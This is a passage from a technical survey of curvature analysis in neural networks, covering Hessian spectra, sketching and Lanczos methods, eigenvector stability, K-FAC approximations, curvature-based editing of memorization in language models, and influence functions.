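The same trained weights can have very different spectra on different text. When Granziol gave a trained language model random tokens, the spectrum had a large peak near zero and no outliers. On news articles, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had outliers and a tail resembling a power law. The outliers therefore seem to depend on regularities in the text as well as on the weights, which is encouraging for using them to study what a model has learned.

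Larger samples of news produced more outliers, whereas the number in image classifiers changes little with sample size. This would fit a spectrum with as many outliers as the vocabulary has tokens, since a larger sample contains more distinct tokens, but short runs without reorthogonalization don't count outliers reliably. For small models, the spectrum seems to stabilize with few examples. Granziol and Juarev saw no meaningful change on Pythia-160M when they increased the sample from 1,000 to 30,000 examples.

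Singh and colleagues derive an exact relation between data and curvature for a much simpler case, a linear network with L layers and squared error. They assume that the inputs vary equally in all directions, that the layers share the same nonzero singular values, and that the network fits its labels perfectly. If the inputs have variance 1 and the largest class makes up a fraction c of the examples, the largest eigenvalue is

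λ₁ = L · c^(1 − 1/L).

With two layers, sharpness is 0.63 when the largest class makes up 10% of the examples and 1.26 when it makes up 40%. Sharpness therefore rises with class imbalance but does not depend on the number of examples.

In the experiments, the trend held under a standard initialization, which breaks the assumption about the layers, and roughly held with a nonlinear activation function. It broke down with raw inputs, which vary much more in some directions than in others. Token frequencies are extremely unequal, so language models might show a similar effect, but their internal activations are not uniform either, and they are trained with cross-entropy. One could test this by reweighting the text so that common tokens count for less and checking whether the largest eigenvalues fall.

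## Finding individual curvature directions

A spectral density gives the sizes of a matrix's eigenvalues but not the directions of its eigenvectors. The matrices [10 0; 0 1] and [5.5 4.5; 4.5 5.5] both have eigenvalues 10 and 1, so their densities are identical, but the sharply curved direction changes only one parameter in the first matrix and both equally in the second. Attributing curvature to a particular mechanism requires eigenvectors, because it involves identifying the relevant weights and how changing them affects the model's behaviour.

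The Lanczos algorithm can approximate individual curvature directions with Ritz vectors. Each Ritz vector is a weighted sum of all the Lanczos vectors, so the program must store them all. It must also compute the matrix-vector products one after another, because each starts from the result of the last. Sketching methods use random vectors chosen in advance, so different machines can compute the products at the same time.

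### Randomized SVD

For a symmetric matrix A, the randomized singular value decomposition (SVD) has four steps:

1. Draw s random vectors as the columns of a matrix Ω, and compute the sketch Y = AΩ.
2. Compute an orthonormal basis Q for the columns of Y.
3. Compute B = AQ, so that QBᵀ approximates A.
4. Compute the SVD of the thin matrix Bᵀ. Its left singular vectors, multiplied by Q, approximate the leading eigenvectors of A, and its singular values approximate the absolute eigenvalues.

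This takes 2s products and stores two p × s matrices. For the Hessian, it is better to find the eigenvectors of the small matrix QᵀB, which keeps the eigenvalues' signs. The program can then discard each column of B after taking its inner products with Q, which halves the memory.

Epperly and colleagues give a bound showing that, with 201 Gaussian vectors, the expected squared error is at most twice that of the best approximation with 100 eigenvectors. But this is the error in the whole matrix, which can be small even when the estimated eigenvectors are inaccurate.

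Suppose one eigenvalue is 100 and a billion others have size 0.01. Multiplying the matrix by a typical Gaussian vector gives a component of about 100 along the large eigenvalue's eigenvector. The other eigenvalues contribute a vector of length 0.01 × √10⁹ ≈ 316, so the product points about 72 degrees away from that eigenvector. The span of 100 such products is still about 18 degrees away from it. Multiplying a single product by the matrix again reduces its angle to about 0.02 degrees, because this multiplies the component along the eigenvector by 100 and shrinks the rest by a factor of 100.

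Subspace iteration repeats this multiplication and keeps only the latest block of vectors, while block Krylov iteration keeps all the blocks and searches their combined span. Lanczos is block Krylov iteration with one vector per block. Larger blocks can find several eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue, which a single starting vector cannot. When the relative gap between the wanted and unwanted eigenvalues is 1%, each round lowers the bound on excess squared error by about 8% for subspace iteration and 55% for block Krylov.

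Epperly and colleagues compared the methods on a matrix from physics with 40,000 rows, allowing each method 330 matrix-vector products. Block Krylov found the 20th eigenvector to ten digits and subspace iteration to two, while a sketch with no repeated multiplication got no digits right. Block Krylov needs more memory, however, because it has to store every block.

### One pass over the data

The Nyström approximation needs only s products, but A must have no negative eigenvalues. It therefore suits the Gauss-Newton matrix and the gradient covariance.

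1. Compute the sketch Y = AΩ.
2. Compute the small core matrix M = ΩᵀY.
3. Factor M as RᵀR, with R triangular, and compute F = YR⁻¹. The approximation is FFᵀ = YM⁻¹Yᵀ.
4. Compute the SVD of F. Its left singular vectors approximate the eigenvectors of A, and its squared singular values approximate the eigenvalues.

The formula for FFᵀ comes from requiring FFᵀ to agree with A on every vector in Ω. FFᵀ never overestimates the curvature in any direction. F can overwrite Y, so the program stores only one large matrix. Since M can be nearly singular, careful implementations drop its smallest pivots or add a small multiple of the identity.

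For the Hessian, positive and negative curvature can cancel in the core M. For example, with A = diag(1, −1) and the single vector (1.01, 1), M is 1.01² − 1 = 0.0201. Dividing by M then gives an estimated eigenvalue of about 100, although the true eigenvalues are 1 and −1.

Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025) introduce SEIGH, a one-pass method that allows negative eigenvalues, in *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*. SEIGH multiplies the Hessian H by a set of random vectors Ω and builds a basis Q from most of the results. It then uses a second, independent set of random vectors Υ to compress the results into a small matrix ΥᵀHΩ. If H is approximately QCQᵀ, this small matrix is approximately (ΥᵀQ)C(QᵀΩ), and solving two least-squares problems recovers C. Multiplying the eigenvectors of C by Q gives approximate eigenvectors of H.

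All these sketches approximate the matrix with a few directions, so they work poorly when it has a diagonal part spread over all directions. For example, a 200-row matrix of ones plus the identity has one eigenvalue of 201 and 199 eigenvalues of 1. The top direction alone leaves a squared error of only about 0.5%, but each further direction removes only one of the 199 equal eigenvalues, so the remaining error falls very slowly. *Sketching Low-Rank Plus Diagonal Matrices* (Fernandez, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) estimates the low-rank and diagonal parts together. The method divides each entry of the sketch by the matching random entry, which makes the diagonal part the same in every column. It then subtracts the average column to remove the diagonal part, and searches for the simplest low-rank part that fits what is left. On the example matrix above, the joint method was far more accurate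 than estimating only one part or estimating the two in sequence, but the paper tests it only on synthetic matrices.

### When a direction is well defined

An accurate estimate of a matrix can still give the wrong eigenvectors when the eigenvalues are close together. Suppose the true matrix is diag(10.001, 9.999) and the estimate has an error of 0.01 in both off-diagonal entries. The eigenvalues change by less than 0.1%, to 10.010 and 9.990, but the top eigenvector turns by 42 degrees, from (1, 0) to about (0.74, 0.67). A researcher would conclude that this direction involves both parameters, when it involves only the first. With diag(10, 9), whose eigenvalues are further apart, the same error turns the top eigenvector by only 0.6 degrees.

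The Davis-Kahan theorem explains the difference. In the version proved by Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, the angle φ between the true and estimated eigenvectors satisfies

sin φ ≤ 2‖E‖ / gap,

where ‖E‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the error matrix, and the gap is the distance from the true eigenvalue to its nearest neighbour. For diag(10, 9) the bound is 0.02 and the actual sine is 0.01. For the first matrix the bound is 10, so it guarantees nothing.

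The subspace spanned by a group of eigenvectors can be stable even when the individual eigenvectors are not. If the first example had a third eigenvalue of 1, an error of size 0.01 could still mix the top two eigenvectors freely, but the plane they span would turn by at most 0.2 degrees, because only the gap between 9.999 and 1 matters for the plane. In that case, one should report the plane, for instance as a projection, and not interpret either eigenvector on its own.

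A smooth power-law spectrum has no such gap. If the i-th eigenvalue is λ₁/i, the gap after the 1,000th is about a millionth of λ₁. Guaranteeing a sine of 0.01 at that gap would require an error below 5 × 10⁻⁹ of λ₁, which is smaller than the relative precision of float32. The theorem therefore can't guarantee the accuracy of the 1,000th eigenvector or of the span of the first 1,000. Averages over a broad band can still be reliable, because small errors mostly mix eigenvectors with their near neighbours, and most of those neighbours are in the same band.

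*Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (Tran and Vu, 2025) shows that a smaller eigenvalue gap can suffice when the error is not strongly correlated with the leading eigenvectors. Suppose the error is a thousandth of the leading eigenvalues and the gap below them is four times the error. The classical bound on the sine of the angle between the true and estimated directions is 0.79, while the new bound can be as low as about 0.18. It is unclear whether sampling errors in a Hessian meet this correlation condition, since gradients tend to vary most along sharply curved directions.

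For a Lanczos run, dividing the residual ‖Ay − θy‖ by the distance from the Ritz value θ to the nearest other eigenvalue also gives a bound on the angle. In the earlier three-by-three example, the residual of 0.70 and the distance of 8.95 give a bound of 4.5 degrees, and the true angle is 4.3. In practice one has to estimate the distance from the other Ritz values, but the run may have merged or missed a close eigenvalue. The residual does not include sampling error, which one can check for by measuring how much the subspaces from two samples of text overlap.

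### A thousand directions in an image classifier

Fernandez and colleagues used SEIGH to compute more than 1,000 approximate Hessian eigenvectors for networks with over ten million parameters. They compared these eigenvectors with pruning masks, which mark the weights to keep when shrinking a network. A magnitude mask keeps the k weights with the largest absolute values. To score the overlap, they measured the fraction of each top-k eigenvector's squared length that lies on the kept weights, then averaged over the k eigenvectors. A random mask that keeps k of a network's p parameters has an expected overlap of k/p.

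The largest network was a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For small k, its overlap exceeded 1,000 times the chance level, though for k = 100 a thousand times chance is still just under 1%. On a 7,030-parameter network, small enough for exact computation, the sketched estimate was close to the true overlap. Random masks scored near chance there, but the best possible mask scored far higher than the magnitude mask. Large weights are therefore more involved in sharp curvature than average, but weight size is a poor guide to where the sharp directions lie.

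The overlap depends only on the subspace, so a sketch can reasonably estimate it even if its individual vectors are inaccurate. The estimates are least precise near the end of the list, and the strongest overlaps were near the beginning. A more serious limitation is that the ResNet-18 had not finished one pass through its training data and classified only 17% of test images correctly. The result describes an early stage of training, and nobody pruned the network to test what the directions do.

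Each decomposition of this network took a little over a day on up to fifteen A100 GPUs. The 1,500 basis vectors fill 70 gigabytes. The program wrote them to disk in parallel but had to load them into memory to orthogonalize them, on a machine with 400 gigabytes of RAM. Fernandez and colleagues say the method does not yet scale to contemporary networks.

### Where the directions lie in a language model

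Meterez and colleagues kept the full Lanczos basis for their 168-million-parameter model, so they could also compute Ritz vectors. They measured how much of a vector lay in each type of layer by adding up its squared entries there. For a vector of length one, these shares sum to 1.

| Part of the spectrum | Where the Ritz vectors lie |
|---|---|
| Head, at batch sizes of 1 and 64 | mostly in the unembedding layer |
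| Tail | spread over layer types, roughly in proportion to their parameter counts |
| Extreme outliers of the preconditioned Hessian, at a batch size of 1,024 | almost entirely in the MLP input weights |

The MLP is the part of each transformer layer that processes every token position separately, and its input weights determine when its neurons become active. The outliers were found in these weights, which fits the group's suggestion that nearly dead neurons cause them. Summing the squared entries for each neuron and comparing the totals with how often each neuron is active would test this more directly.

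The result for the tail is harder to interpret because there are only 1,200 Ritz vectors for 168 million eigenvectors, so each represents about 140,000 on average. A tail Ritz vector is a random mixture of the eigenvectors in its group, so it would look evenly spread across layers even if each of those eigenvectors lay in a single layer. The result for the head does not have this problem, because if a mixture lies almost entirely in the unembedding layer, most of the eigenvectors in it must lie there too.

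### Storing the vectors

In float32, each vector takes four bytes per parameter.

| Parameters | One vector | 10 vectors | 1,200 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 million | 0.67 GB | 6.7 GB | 0.8 TB |
| 7 billion | 28 GB | 280 GB | 34 TB |
| 100 billion | 400 GB | 4 TB | 480 TB |

For a model with 100 billion parameters, 1,200 vectors would fill the memory of 6,000 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the model itself. Several methods reduce this memory use, but each has a drawback.

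Restricting the calculation to a layer with 1% of the parameters reduces the space its vectors take to 1%. The curvature found is still real, because it is the curvature along a direction that changes only that layer, but the calculation misses interactions between layers. In the two-parameter model, f = abx, the separate curvatures are 5 for a and 20 for b. We can't tell from these two values that raising a and lowering b in proportion leaves the output almost unchanged. This is a serious loss for studying circuits, which often span several layers.

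Storing the vectors in a 16-bit format halves the storage, but the rounding errors matter in long runs. Projecting each vector onto a few thousand random directions saves much more space and approximately preserves the inner products between vectors, so one can still compare subspaces. But the projection discards the individual entries, which are needed to find which parts of the network a direction involves or to edit the weights along it.

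**Moving the vectors to disk** keeps all the information but is slow, because full reorthogonalization reads every earlier vector at every step. For 1,200 steps at 100 billion parameters, even one pass per step means reading about 290 petabytes, which takes 33 days at 100 gigabytes per second.

Lanczos can be run twice to save memory. The first run saves only the small matrix T. The second repeats the same steps and adds a multiple of each Lanczos vector to each of the few Ritz vectors of interest, so only those Ritz vectors need permanent storage. This doubles the number of matrix-vector products and rules out full reorthogonalization, so it is best for a few well-separated outliers.

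Lanczos runs can show how a band of the spectrum is distributed across layers without computing eigenvectors. If a run starts from a random vector that is zero outside one layer, the weight it gives each eigenvector is, on average, proportional to the share of that eigenvector's squared length in that layer. One run per type of layer would therefore give the average shares for each band. Each run could store just three vectors at a time, or 1.2 terabytes at 100 billion parameters, because lost orthogonality affects weights much less than counts of Ritz values.

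## Kronecker-factored and block-diagonal approximations

An eigenvector of a whole model's curvature matrix has one entry per parameter, so only a few fit in memory. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) avoids this limit by assuming that each weight matrix can be treated separately and its curvature approximated with two small matrices, which are enough to compute any approximate eigenvector when needed. These assumptions need separate testing because more computation cannot correct them if they are wrong, whereas a Ritz vector becomes more accurate with more Lanczos steps.

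### K-FAC for one linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input activations a by a weight matrix W to get s = Wa. Let g be the loss gradient with respect to s. Changing the weight Wᵢⱼ affects only sᵢ, at a rate of aⱼ, so the gradient for that weight is gᵢaⱼ. The Fisher matrix's entry for two weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ is therefore the average of

(gᵢaⱼ)(gₖaₗ) = (aⱼaₗ)(gᵢgₖ).

*Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) replaces the average of this product with the product of two averages. If A is the average of aaᵀ and B is the average of ggᵀ, the entry becomes AⱼₗBᵢₖ. The matrix with these entries is the Kronecker product A ⊗ B. The labels used to compute g must come from the model's own predictions; otherwise, the result approximates the gradient covariance instead.

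The eigenvectors of A ⊗ B can be built from those of A and B. If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of B with eigenvalue λ, then uvᵀ is an eigenvector of A ⊗ B with eigenvalue λμ. It has the same shape as W, and adding it to W adds u to the layer's output, scaled by the dot product of v and the input.

A 4,096 by 4,096 layer has 16.8 million weights. The table includes the eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, described below.

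| Curvature of one layer | Numbers stored | Size in float32 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Fisher block | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 petabytes |
| K-FAC | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 134 megabytes |
| EK-FAC | 5.0 × 10⁷ | 201 megabytes |

K-FAC thus needs about eight million times less storage than the exact block. It makes three independence assumptions:

- **Between weight matrices.** K-FAC sets the entries for weights in different matrices to zero, which makes the full matrix block-diagonal.
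- **Between activations and gradients.** The derivation treats aⱼaₗ and gᵢgₖ as independent. Martens and Grosse show that the error disappears if activations and gradients are jointly Gaussian, but they know of no reason to expect this in practice.
- **Between token positions.** A transformer uses the same weights at every position, and attention lets one prediction depend on many positions. The exact gradient is a sum over them, but language-model implementations often treat each position as a separate example.

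Martens and Grosse's training method uses the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which a block-diagonal matrix approximated reasonably well in their small test network. They did not claim that the Fisher matrix itself is block-diagonal, and in that network it clearly was not. Their result for the inverse therefore does not justify reading eigenvectors from the blocks in interpretability work.

### What the eigenvalue correction repairs

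George, Laurent and colleagues introduced EK-FAC in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018). EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but replaces each eigenvalue λμ with the average squared component of the gradient along that eigenvector. They proved that these eigenvalues minimize the squared error for those eigenvectors, so EK-FAC is always at least as close to the exact block as K-FAC. The correction takes one extra pass over the data, according to *Under the Influence* (2026), which evaluates influence functions (estimates of how training examples affect a model's outputs).

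Two small cases show what the correction can and cannot do. Each has a layer with two inputs and one output, and two equally common examples.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 1) and (2, −1) |
| Mean squared output gradients | 1 and 9 | 1 and 9 |
| Exact block | [2 0; 0 4.5] | [20 −8; −8 5] |
| K-FAC | [10 0; 0 2.5] | [20 0; 0 5] |
| EK-FAC | [2 0; 0 4.5] | [20 0; 0 5] |

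In the first case, K-FAC ranks the two directions in the wrong order because the larger input occurs with the smaller gradient. EK-FAC recovers the exact block. In the second case, the true top eigenvector is 23 degrees away from K-FAC's. EK-FAC cannot rotate K-FAC's eigenvector, so it gives the same answer.

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured how much each approximation contributes to the total error. They introduced the approximations one at a time, using networks trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits and small enough that the full Hessian could be computed. To measure the error, they multiplied gradients by the approximate inverse Hessian and then by the true Hessian, which would return the original gradients if the approximation were perfect.

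| Approximation | Share of error at depth 1 | Share of error at depth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton matrix instead of Hessian | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| No coupling between layers | 6.6% | 12.6% |
| Kronecker-factored eigenvectors | 28.5% | 26.8% |
| Uncorrected eigenvalues | 64.8% | 58.1% |

The uncorrected eigenvalues caused most of the error, and EK-FAC removes that part. Ignoring coupling between layers caused less of it, about 20% in wider networks of depth 1, but this share grew with depth. The networks were not transformers and had at most 128 units per layer, so the shares may be very different in a language model.

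### A test for coupling between layers

Granziol and Juarev tested the block-diagonal assumption on two language models, with one block per transformer layer. They multiplied the Hessian by a random probe vector. For each layer, they set the probe to zero everywhere outside that layer, multiplied again, and compared the two products' entries for that layer using relative error and cosine similarity. If layers did not interact, the relative error would be 0 and the cosine similarity would be 1.

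| Model | Text | Layers | Relative error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.6B | WikiText | 28 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek code model, 1.3 billion parameters | coding solutions | 24 | 1.21 | 0.004 |

In the code model, only the last layer had a much higher cosine. Granziol and Juarev conclude that layers are strongly coupled and that block-diagonal approximations "can fail catastrophically".

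A consistency check supports the result for Qwen but not for the code model. A layer's full product is the sum of a part from the layer itself and a part from the rest of the model. These parts depend on different random entries of the probe, so they should be nearly perpendicular in a large model. The squared relative error and the squared cosine should then add up to 1, by Pythagoras' theorem. Granziol and Juarev's reported means and standard deviations give average squares of 0.889 and 0.111 for Qwen, which add up to 1.00, but the sum for the code model is 1.51.

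The code model's figures imply that a typical layer's own product was about 70% as long as the full product but almost perpendicular to it. If the products were exact, their cosine should also have been about 0.7, because the layer's own product is one part of the full product. Strong coupling cannot explain this discrepancy, but numerical noise or using different batches of text for the two products can.

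Noise could plausibly explain the difference between the two products, which averaged only 0.0044 per layer. Granziol and Juarev expect finite differences in bfloat16 to have an error of about 0.01 over the whole vector, or roughly 0.002 per layer. They mention mixed-precision arithmetic for this experiment but don't give the number format of the products. Computing the same product twice would show how much of the difference is noise.

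The Qwen result therefore deserves more weight. About 89% of the squared length of a layer's product came from outside the layer. If the 27 other layers contributed equally, each coupling would be about half as large as the layer's own curvature. This is surprising given a theoretical result, cited by Hong and colleagues, that coupling becomes negligible when there are many output classes, as in a language model. But the proof covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at random initialization.

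Even so, the test gives little information about the top eigenvectors. The probe is isotropic, so it weights all couplings equally. In the previous section's example, with one eigenvalue of 100 and a billion of size 0.01, the small eigenvalues supply 91% of the squared length of a typical product. A block-diagonal approximation could therefore represent the large eigenvalue perfectly and still fail the test. A more relevant test would take a Ritz vector y from the top of the spectrum and compare the curvature yᵀHy with the sum of the curvatures from each layer's part of y alone. This requires one extra product per layer.

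The test also used the Hessian H, whereas K-FAC approximates the Fisher matrix, which omits the residual term R. As Hong and colleagues explain, in networks with piecewise-linear activation functions R has nonzero entries only between blocks. In the two-parameter model, R likewise has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it. Transformers are not piecewise linear, but R could still account for some of the measured coupling. Repeating the test with Gauss-Newton products would show how much.

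In another respect the test was too lenient on K-FAC, because K-FAC also ignores the coupling between the weight matrices within each transformer layer.

### Where the missing coupling matters

Ignoring the coupling between layers seems to matter little for training. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) used the Gauss-Newton matrix to choose the training steps of a 150-million-parameter language model. Training with the full matrix reached a target loss in 54 steps, compared with 78 for a version without coupling between layers and 292 for SOAP, a strong existing optimizer. The layerwise version therefore achieved 90% of the full matrix's reduction in steps relative to SOAP. An optimizer only needs a good step, so this result doesn't show that the coupling can also be ignored in circuit analysis, which has to find out which layers work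 together.

Compression experiments show that some of the coupling affects behaviour. In *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026) approximate the gradient covariance across layers by a sum of Kronecker products plus the exact diagonal. They tested this on four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Using a single Kronecker product, the method took about 40 minutes on one GPU for a model with a billion parameters.

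They then rounded the weights of two types of matrix to four bits at once, and subtracted the damage that each caused alone from the total. Among pairs of one attention matrix and one MLP matrix, the excess damage was largest for those that included the value projection, the matrix that computes what an attention head passes on. Their approximation also showed the strongest coupling for these pairs. It failed to predict the damage from pairs that included the attention output projection, possibly because rounding is too large a change for a local quadratic approximation.

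The behavioural results are stronger evidence than the approximation. On an 8,000-parameter network with a known Hessian, the approximation explained only 18% of the Hessian's squared entries with one Kronecker product and 42% with 16. The claim that value projections are the most fragile part of the model depends on dividing the damage by the number of parameters. When Yusupov and colleagues removed 90% of the weights of one matrix type in Qwen2.5-7B, average benchmark accuracy fell by 3.2 points for the value projections and 34.1 points for the gate projections in the MLP.

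### Ordering a language model's weights by curvature

Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC to separate memorization from more general abilities in OLMo-2 7B. They ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and computed A and B for its MLP weight matrices, with labels drawn from the model's predictions.

They first compared how strongly memorized and ordinary text activate different parts of the spectrum. At the MLP input in layer 22, memorized text activated the lowest-curvature half of the directions 23.1% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the highest-curvature 10% of directions 26% more strongly than memorized text did. Activation by ordinary text, relative to memorized text, rose steadily with curvature across four bands. The singular vectors of the weight matrices also separated the two kinds of text in some layers, but not in a consistent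 order.

The edit that followed has four steps:

1. Write each weight matrix as W = ΣCᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ is the amount of the component uᵢvⱼᵀ in W.
2. Sort the components by their K-FAC eigenvalues λᵢμⱼ.
3. Keep the components with the largest eigenvalues until these add up to 60% of the total.
4. Set all the other Cᵢⱼ to zero.

The group applied it to the gate and up projections, the two matrices that read the MLP's input, in layers 23 to 25.

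| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recitation of training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Exact recitation of historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
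| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 32.8% | 30.4% |

For the training passages, the model saw 64 tokens and had to produce the next 48. A rival method, which uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to remove, did nearly as well on these passages, cutting recitation to 6.0%. But recitation was still 60.0% on the quotations, which the method had not trained on.

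In one word problem, the edited model repeated the original's reasoning exactly but miscalculated 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. On companies' chief executives, it fell by 78% of its original level, while on the most common kinds of fact it changed by only a few points.

The contrast between arithmetic and logic is large, but the gains in logic are uncertain because the improvement on the Boolean task amounts to only 12 of 250 questions. The removed directions also helped the model predict ordinary text. Removing them raised perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase in loss of 0.18 per token.

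**Why memorized passages look flat on average.** Suppose each of a million passages has a curvature of 1,000 along its own private direction, and all of them have a curvature of 1 along a shared direction. Averaged over the passages, the curvature is 0.001 along each private direction and still 1 along the shared one. Each passage is sharp when measured alone, but an edit that removes directions with low average curvature removes the private ones first. Merullo and colleagues write that the private directions "largely cancel in the average", but "are diluted" is more accurate, because contributions to the Fisher matrix are never negative in any direction.

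Although this explanation does not depend on K-FAC, the edit ranks directions by K-FAC's uncorrected eigenvalues λᵢμⱼ. These eigenvalues caused most of the error in the experiments of Hong and colleagues, and they reversed the order of the directions in the first small case above. Rerunning the edit with EK-FAC's eigenvalues would show whether a more accurate ranking separates recitation from arithmetic any better.

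In the 7B model, cutting small singular values suppressed recitation about as well as the K-FAC edit did (see the first section). Image classifiers provide better evidence that curvature is needed. Merullo and colleagues trained one with random labels on 10% of its images, and both edits reduced its recall of those labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. The classifier then gave the correct label for 66.5% of these images after the K-FAC edit and 58.9% after the singular-value edit.

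Merullo and colleagues describe several limitations:

- They do not claim to have erased the memories, which may return after further training. In a stress test that varied the position of the prompt, the average exact match with the memorized text doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.
- They cannot say why arithmetic depends on low-curvature directions. These might hold memorized sums, or a precise algorithm that few inputs use.
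- Estimates of the smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unstable, although they do not expect this to affect the edit.
- The edit needs no examples of memorized text, but they did use such examples to choose which layers to edit.

### Later uses for memory and editing

*AI Engram* (2026) searches for memory traces in a model's weights. In addition to the K-FAC approximation, it assumes that B is a multiple of the identity matrix, so only the input activations determine which directions are sharp. Under these assumptions, removing a trace is equivalent to one natural-gradient step (a gradient step multiplied by the inverse Fisher matrix) on the loss for the material to forget. Repeating the edit on OLMo-2 with B replaced by the identity would test whether the output gradients add useful information.

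*CrispEdit* (2026) uses low-curvature directions to add information instead of removing it. It projects each update onto directions with low curvature under K-FAC, to change specific behaviour without damaging the model's other abilities. But arithmetic and recall of rare facts in OLMo-2 depended on such directions, so such edits may damage those abilities while scores on most other benchmarks stay the same.

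## Gradient covariance, random projection and influence functions

K-FAC shrinks the Fisher matrix by assuming a structure for each layer. Another way to handle curvature at scale is to keep each training example's gradient, shrunk by a random projection. These gradients use the data's own labels, so they describe the gradient covariance C, not the Fisher matrix F. Researchers mainly use them to estimate which training examples are responsible for a model's output, and have tested the estimates by retraining models without those examples.

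### When the gradient covariance departs from the Fisher matrix

Suppose only two tokens can follow a context. The model gives the first token probability q, and that token comes next in the data with frequency r. The derivative of the loss with respect to the first token's logit is q − 1 when that token comes next and q when it does not. The Fisher matrix averages the square of this derivative over the model's predicted distribution, which gives q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q). The gradient covariance averages the same square over the data, which gives r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q².

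| Situation | q | r | Fisher | Gradient covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability matches the data | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Memorized text | 0.99 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| Overconfident model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

On memorized text, C is 99 times smaller than F, and for the overconfident model it is 4.6 times larger.

Attribution methods usually compute one gradient per document, which adds a second difference. The document's gradient is a sum over tokens, so its outer product contains a cross term for every pair of tokens. If the labels are sampled from the model, these cross terms average to zero. With real labels they remain, unless the model's errors at different positions are unrelated.

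### The spectrum of N gradients

Let Γ be the N × p matrix whose rows are the gradients. The matrix C = ΓᵀΓ/N is p × p, but the Gram matrix ΓΓᵀ/N, whose entries are the inner products between gradients divided by N, is only N × N. They have the same nonzero eigenvalues, as JᵀJ and JJᵀ do, and multiplying an eigenvector of the Gram matrix with a nonzero eigenvalue by Γᵀ gives an eigenvector of C. In the two-parameter model, the gradients are (2, 4) and (0, 0), so the Gram matrix is [10 0; 0 0] and its top eigenvalue is 10, as before.

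The Gram matrix for 5,000 examples takes 100 megabytes, whatever the size of the model. The gradients themselves would take 20 terabytes for a billion-parameter model, but those of linear layers don't need to be stored. In a linear layer, each token contributes the outer product of an output gradient δ and an input activation a. The inner product of two such contributions is (δ·δ′)(a·a′), so a program can sum these products over pairs of tokens without forming either gradient.

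Each gradient adds at most one new direction, so C has at most N nonzero eigenvalues, or N − 1 if it is centred. Those eigenvalues can also be far from the true ones. In the earlier example, a million gradients came from a distribution with a billion eigenvalues equal to 1, and the nonzero sample eigenvalues averaged 1,000. If the gradients are normally distributed, random matrix theory puts nearly all of them between 938 and 1,064. It also predicts what happens when one true eigenvalue is larger than the rest:

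| True eigenvalue | Sample eigenvalue | Angle between true and sample eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | hidden among the others | close to 90° |
| 100 | 1,110 | 73° |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 45° |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 18° |

Noise adds roughly tr(C)/N, here 1,000, to each large eigenvalue. The distortion is much milder when the eigenvalues decay. If the i-th of a billion eigenvalues is 1/i, the trace is only 21.3, and with a million gradients the noise adds about 0.00002. With 5,000 gradients it adds about 0.004, which is as large as the 250th eigenvalue, so the spectrum beyond that point is mostly noise.

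### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's loss on some query would change if training had left out one example. *Under the Influence* derives it in three steps. First, give the example with gradient g a small extra weight w in the average training loss. At the new minimum the total gradient is still zero, so the parameters must move at a rate −H⁻¹g as w grows. Leaving the example out corresponds to w = −1/N. The query's loss, with gradient g′, therefore changes by about

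(1/N) g′ᵀH⁻¹g.

A positive value means that leaving the example out would raise the loss on the query, so the example helped.

The two-parameter model shows when this works. Only the product ab matters, so we can treat it as a single parameter c. The best fit to the points (1, 0) and (3, 6) is c = 1.8, where the Hessian is 5. The two points have gradients of 1.8 and −1.8, so the formula predicts shifts of 0.18 in opposite directions.

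| Point left out | Predicted c | c after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.98 | 2 |
| (3, 6) | 1.62 | 0 |

The second prediction is off by a factor of ten because that point supplies nine tenths of the curvature and the formula leaves the Hessian unchanged. In a large dataset, a single example rarely supplies so much of the curvature, but a group of similar documents might.

Neural networks also violate other assumptions of the derivation. Training usually stops before reaching a minimum, and the Hessian may have zero or negative eigenvalues. The usual remedy is to replace H with A + λI, where A approximates F or C and λ is a small positive number called a ridge. *Under the Influence* points out that such fixes move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect it is supposed to measure.

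### Preserved distances and lost inverses

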